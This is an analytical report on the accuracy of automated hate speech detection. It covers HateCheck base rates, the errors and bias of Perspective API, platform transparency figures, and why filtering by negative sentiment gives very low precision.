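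HateCheck also has an artificially high share of hateful sentences, more than two thirds, compared with an average of 0.7% of tweets in the samples that Tonneau and colleagues collected. If a detector caught 96% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless ones, roughly like the models that Wang and Song tested, then in 10,000 tweets with 70 hateful ones it would catch 67 and wrongly flag about 397, for a precision of 0.14. Real results would differ because most tweets are easier to classify than HateCheck's deliberately tricky harmless sentences, while real hate is often less clear than a test sentence.

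Tonneau and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises precision over all possible cut-offs and is high when a detector ranks hateful posts above the rest. Across models and languages, it averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing research datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of this fall occurs because hate is much rarer in the tweets, where a random ranking would score about 0.7%, compared with nearly 70% on HateCheck. The low score is still a practical problem, because none of the best detectors reached both a precision and a recall above 50% at any cut-off, in any language or country.

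In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) gave tweets from the same day to GPT-5.1, a newer language model, with a definition that classed general profanity and merely offensive posts as harmless. It caught a high share of the hate only by flagging many harmless tweets. They also examined the harmless tweets among the 0.5% that the best conventional detectors scored as most hateful. Offensive tweets that attacked no protected group were the largest source of error, making up 38% of all tweets in that top 0.5%. Most of the other errors were tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, or whose meaning depended on context or spelling.

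This ranking is more useful to a platform than a HateCheck score because it shows which errors moderators would meet most often. Rudeness ranks first, and a sentiment score helps least there because rude posts and hateful posts are both negative. The ranking covers only false positives near the top of the list, so it doesn't measure how much politely worded hate the detectors placed far below.

Labels from a large collection of Icelandic comments also suggest that negative sentiment does little to narrow the search for hate speech. GPT-4o mini rated more than 180,000 of about 800,000 comments as negative, but only 6,672 as clearly hate speech. Even if all 6,672 were negative, at least 96% of the negative comments would not be clearly hateful. People checked only a selection of these labels, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

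Training a detector on the test sentences does not reliably fix its weaknesses. In *Checking HateCheck* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022), a detector trained this way improved mainly on features related to those in its training data, while its performance on ordinary hate-speech data fell. The detector had learned the style of HateCheck's short, tidy sentences, and few real posts are written that way.

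## Deployed systems and the cost of flagging by sentiment

The errors of Perspective, Google's tool for scoring the toxicity of comments, are unusually well documented. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017, and publishers including the New York Times adopted it to moderate comments. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Perspective estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude or abusive, rather than whether its sentiment is negative. But many of the same words affect both scores, so Perspective's errors are a useful guide to those a sentiment filter would make.

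### Perspective and the tweets about Amber Heard

In 2016 the actress Amber Heard accused her husband, the actor Johnny Depp, of domestic violence. Strathern and Pfeffer (2022), in *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny*, collected 266,579 tweets from 2019 to 2021 that mentioned her Twitter account and studied the 5,000 most retweeted.

Two annotators sorted these tweets into eleven classes of misogyny. The four explicit classes included personal insults and calls for punishment, and the seven implicit ones included sarcasm, doubts about her account and claims that she wanted revenge or money. A tweet with both kinds counted as explicit. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.78 for explicit and 0.74 for implicit misogyny. Strathern and Pfeffer then compared the labels with Perspective's toxicity scores, which run from 0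 to 1. Google recommended a cut-off of 0.7.

| Kind of tweet | Share of tweets | Average toxicity | How the scores were spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit misogyny | 35.6% | 0.572 | Peak above 0.7 |
| Implicit misogyny | 30.3% | 0.493 | Almost even, with more very low scores than very high ones |
| Other | 34.1% | 0.193 | Almost none high |

Perspective only partly detected explicit misogyny, since the average score was below the recommended cut-off. It did worse when the wording was calm. A tweet thanking Heard for proving that nobody would ever take male victims seriously scored 0.28, and one from a user who would not encourage a daughter or sister to do what Heard did scored 0.20. A crude joke about an incident in Depp's bed scored 0.69.

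The average of 0.493 probably overstates how highly Perspective scores implicit abuse. It equals the unweighted mean of the seven implicit classes' averages, and many tweets in those classes also contained explicit abuse, which would raise the scores. The average for sarcasm was only 0.356.

However, some of the low scores may be correct. The implicit classes include support for Depp and the claim that Heard was the perpetrator rather than the victim. Many readers would see "justice for Johnny Depp" as taking a side in a dispute, not as misogyny. The annotators also looked at linked images and videos, which Perspective could not analyze. The near absence of high scores among the "other" tweets is only weak evidence that Perspective rarely flags harmless posts, because that group included advertising.

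Strathern and Pfeffer did not measure sentiment. They describe the sarcastic thank-you tweet as using only positive words, but it contains "failure" and "victims", which a sentiment list would probably count as negative. Their results show that a tool sensitive to rude wording misses much calmly worded hostility, but they do not show how VADER would have scored the same tweets.

### Audits of other speech

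Perspective also flags harmless posts by the people it is supposed to protect. Dias Oliva and colleagues (2021) ran it on drag queens' tweets. According to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), the audit showed that Perspective systematically over-flagged LGBTQ communities and counter-speech. Drag queens often use mock insults and reclaimed slurs as banter, which a tool that scores isolated sentences cannot distinguish from an attack.

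*Bye Bye Perspective API* describes a similar pattern for African American English, which both Perspective and academic classifiers flag disproportionately. The training labels are one likely cause, since Sap and colleagues found that features of the dialect correlate with hate-speech labels in datasets. Outsiders cannot establish the cause in Perspective, because Jigsaw did not document who labelled its data.

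Some of Perspective's errors are unrelated to tone. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) notes that in 2017 "I am a woman" received twice the toxicity score of "I am a man", and found similar results three years later. Both sentences are neutral, so a sentiment word list would score them the same.

*Lost in Moderation* tested Perspective and four other commercial moderation services in 2024, using more than five million queries. The test collections were about half abusive and half harmless. The table compares Perspective with Amazon Comprehend, one of the two most consistent services.

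| Test collection | Perspective: harmless flagged | Perspective: abusive missed | Amazon: harmless flagged | Amazon: abusive missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (long, explicit) | 3% | 21% | 8% | 8% |
| HateXplain (short, explicit) | 42% | 21% | 44% | 20% |
| SBIC (implicit, written by people) | 22% | 55% | 13% | 25% |
| ToxiGen (implicit, partly machine-written) | 1% | 75% | 7% | 52% |

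Perspective missed between half and three quarters of the implicit abuse, which fits the Amber Heard results. Google's Natural Language service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the texts were harmless, so it was mostly reacting to the subject.

Choosing a cut-off score is also difficult. Xu and colleagues interpret a Perspective score of 0.7 as meaning that seven in ten people would find a comment toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of interpretation in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* by asking 17,280 Americans to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. For comments that Perspective scored as 90% likely to be toxic, only half the participants agreed. People who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment as toxic, other things being equal, so no single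 cut-off suits everyone.

### What is replacing Perspective

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw explains that advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool, and offers users no direct help moving to another service.

No single tool has taken its place. *Bye Bye Perspective API* reviews the main candidates:

- Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, learned from data that Jigsaw released for competitions. Its documentation warns that it tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.
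- OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into thirteen categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that apply a policy written by the operator. They can therefore follow a precise definition of hate speech, but the results depend on how well the operator writes it.

Some communities are moving to general language models. In a support thread, the forum software maker Discourse advises users of its Perspective plugin to switch to its AI and automation features.

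The replacements do not produce the same scores as Perspective. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found that, on a collection of tweets, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with those from OpenAI's service. A correlation of 0.72 means that about half the variation in one set of scores is unrelated to the other. A forum that switches tools but keeps its old cut-off will flag different posts.

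### Error rates that platforms publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish the accuracy and error rates of their automated moderation. The figures below show how well platforms' purpose-built moderation systems perform, though none isolates errors caused by tone. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three main kinds of automation, none of which requires a separate sentiment score: limits on how fast accounts can act, matching against known violations, and AI models trained on reviewers' decisions.

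Meta removed 923,388 items from Facebook in the EU for hateful conduct in the first half of 2025, 49% automatically. Users contested 197,216 removals, and Meta restored 22,804 items, 12% of those contested and about 2.5% of those removed. Meta also reduced the visibility of 48,115 items on suspicion of hateful conduct, almost always automatically. Users contested 9,516 of these decisions, and Meta reversed 46% of them. The higher reversal rate is unsurprising, because Meta can reduce an item's visibility without finding that it broke a rule.

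Meta later restored 4.1% of the items that automated systems had acted on under any of its rules on Facebook and Instagram. For posts and similar content on Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Meta warns that some restored items were not errors and that some items acted on in error are never restored. These figures leave out people who don't know how to appeal or don't think it worthwhile.

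Error rates also depend on the denominator. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta estimates that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That is a share of content posted, not of removals. If a platform removed 1% of all content, including 0.1% by mistake, one removal in ten would be wrong.

According to Social Media Today, TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, with a stated precision of 97.6%. The precision figure covers every rule, including ones much easier to enforce than a ban on hate speech, and doesn't count the abuse that the systems missed.

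Outside reviewers see more of the hate speech that platforms miss. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, reviewed 1,433 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech. It disagreed with the platform in 70% of them, and with 35 of the 77 hate-speech removals it reviewed (*Transparency Report*, 2026). People mostly bring disputes they expect to win, so these are not general error rates, but they show that platforms wrongly leave up a good deal of hate speech and also remove harmless posts.

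### The arithmetic of flagging negative posts

Suppose a platform flags every negative tweet, that 32% of hateful tweets and 22% of other tweets are negative (the shares that Jaki and De Smedt found for right-wing accounts and safe tweets), and that 1% of tweets are hateful. In 100,000 tweets:

1. There are 1,000 hateful tweets and 99,000 others.
2. The filter flags 32% of the hateful ones, or 320.
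3. It also flags 22% of the others, or 21,780.
4. It flags 22,100 tweets in total, so its precision is 320 / 22,100, or about 1.4%.

The sentiment filter misses 68% of hateful tweets, and 98.6% of the tweets it flags are not hateful. Moderators would read 69 flagged tweets for each hateful one they found, compared with 100 if they picked tweets at random.

A stronger sentiment signal improves precision, but most flagged tweets would still be harmless. Jha and Mamidi found that 86.5% of openly hostile sexist tweets and 15.7% of harmless ones were negative, the widest gap between abusive and harmless posts in the studies covered here. If 1% of tweets were openly hostile and sexist and the rest harmless, a filter with those rates would flag 865 hostile tweets and 15,543 harmless ones in every 100,000, a precision of 5.3%.

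The base rate matters even more. If 10% of tweets were hateful, a sample of 100,000 would contain 10,000 hateful tweets and 90,000 others. The weaker signal would flag 3,200 of the hateful tweets and 19,800 of the others, a precision of 13.9%. The stronger one would flag 8,650 and 14,130, a precision of 38.0%. On ordinary Twitter, the base rate is usually below 1%. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.4% of English tweets and 1.7% of tweets from India were hateful.

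| Share of tweets that are hateful | Precision, weaker signal (32% and 22%) | Precision, stronger signal (86.5% and 15.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 13.9% | 38.0% |

The results are so poor because hateful tweets are rare. At a base rate of 1%, there is one hateful tweet for every 99 others. Flagging negative tweets multiplies these odds by the share of hateful tweets that are negative divided by the share of harmless tweets that are negative. This ratio is 1.45 for the weaker signal (32 / 22) and 5.5 for the stronger one, but it would have to be 99 for half of the flagged tweets to be hateful. A filter that caught 86.5% of the hate would therefore have to flag fewer than 0.9% of harmless tweets, and far more of them than that are complaints, bad news or grief.

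Trained detectors find much more of the hate than sentiment filters do, and moderators have less to read. Tonneau and colleagues calculated how much hate moderators would find by reading tweets in ranked order from the top. In most of their languages and countries, moderators would find 70% to 90% of the hate by reading the top 10%, though only 40% in Turkish. The weaker sentiment filter sends moderators 22% of the tweets and finds 32% of the hate. Even with the detectors, moderators would have a lot to read, since a tenth of a day's English tweets was 5.1 million. If they read only the top 1%, they would find 20% to 40% of the hate.

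### Removing posts automatically

Sentiment is unsuitable as a filter that deletes posts because it would remove too many harmless ones. At a base rate of 1%, the weaker signal would delete about 22% of the platform's harmless posts, more than 200 times the share that Meta estimates it removes by mistake. The comparison is rough because Meta's estimate covers images and videos as well as text.

Most of these errors would affect people who write about bad things, such as mourners, users reporting deaths in a war, dissatisfied customers, and people who answer abuse by quoting or condemning it. The misses would harm the targets of calmly worded abuse, who would keep receiving it while the platform deleted their angry replies.

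Appeals would correct only some of the damage and would take a lot of work to handle. If users contested about 21% of removals, as they did for hateful conduct on Facebook, the filter would generate roughly 4,700 appeals for every 100,000 tweets. Raising the cut-off would reduce deletions, but as the VADER examples showed, the harshest wording is not always the most hateful.

### Screening posts for a second classifier

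A sentiment tool costs very little to run, so a platform might use one to choose which posts to send to a slower, better classifier. With the stronger signal, that classifier would have to process only 16% of the posts.

The drawback is that the system can catch only the hate that the screen lets through, which is 32% with the weaker signal. The screen would also discard nearly all sexist tweets phrased as praise, so many of the missed tweets would target women. In seven of the twelve samples, attacks over gender were already over-represented among the hateful tweets that Tonneau and colleagues' best detectors ranked too low.

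The argument for screening is that it could also remove false positives. Suppose the second classifier catches 90% of the hateful posts it receives and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones. Without a screen, it would flag 900 hateful posts and 3,960 harmless ones out of 100,000 posts, for a precision of 18.5%. With the stronger sentiment screen, it would flag about 779 hateful posts and, if its errors were unrelated to tone, about 622 harmless ones, which would raise its precision to 56%.

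That assumption is unrealistic because classifiers' false positives are mostly insults, swearing and quoted hate, and most such posts are negative, so they would pass the screen. If all 3,960 wrongly flagged posts were negative, the screen would remove none of them, and precision would fall to 16%. The true result is probably closer to this case. A small trained detector is therefore a better first screen than a sentiment score, because it can rank a neutrally worded attack above a negative weather report.

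### Adding sentiment to other signals

A classifier that uses sentiment alongside the words of a post can learn to give sentiment little weight, so it does less harm than flagging by sentiment alone. But adding sentiment also brings little benefit, except perhaps to a forum that uses a simple word-based classifier to find rude comments.

When a system combines a sentiment score with a classifier, errors such as a harmless complaint pushed over the cut-off are harder to spot than in a sentiment filter, because a flagged post doesn't show how much its tone contributed. People who swear affectionately could be penalised twice, because the same words can raise both scores.

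On the evidence, an operator can reasonably use sentiment in a classifier if it compares the classifier with and without sentiment on a random sample of its own posts. It should measure errors separately for counter-speech, dialects and polite abuse, because an overall gain could hide a loss in one of them. It is also safer to use the score only to decide the order in which moderators read posts, since a mistaken score would then delay a review rather than delete a post. Facebook already orders its review queue by severity, by how fast a post is spreading and by the likelihood of a violation.

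### Following a community over time

Researchers also use sentiment to describe whole communities, as Hill did with football forums. A change in average sentiment is a very poor measure of a change in hate, even though some individual errors cancel out in the average.

With the weaker signal, the share of negative tweets is 22% plus a tenth of the hateful share. If hate doubled from 1% to 2% of tweets, the negative share would rise from 22.1% to 22.2%. In a sample of 100,000 tweets, chance alone moves that figure by about 0.13 points. Even if every tweet became hateful, the negative share would reach only 32%, a rise of 10 points. The share of negative messages in the pro-Israel Telegram channels rose by 15 points in the week after Iran's missile attack, so under these assumptions a single news event can move sentiment more than any change in hate could.

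The tool's scores can also change between versions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored a set of text prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and about 200 changed the other way. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, this was a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Anyone tracking a forum with Perspective over the same period might have mistaken the change in the tool for a large drop in toxicity. A published word list such as VADER's avoids this problem because researchers can rerun the same version on old and new posts, though it will miss new slang.

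These errors harm the members of the community. A forum can look more hateful than it is if its members are grieving or losing matches, and it can look healthy if they express contempt cheerfully. Moderation teams may then assign their limited staff to the wrong forums.

The evidence permits using sentiment to track mood, as long as researchers describe it as mood. To track hate, they need people to label a random sample of posts from each period. A sample of 20,000 posts, the size of each one Tonneau and colleagues labelled, would let them estimate a 1% rate to within about 0.14 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a doubling of the rate, which the sentiment of 100,000 posts would not reliably show.
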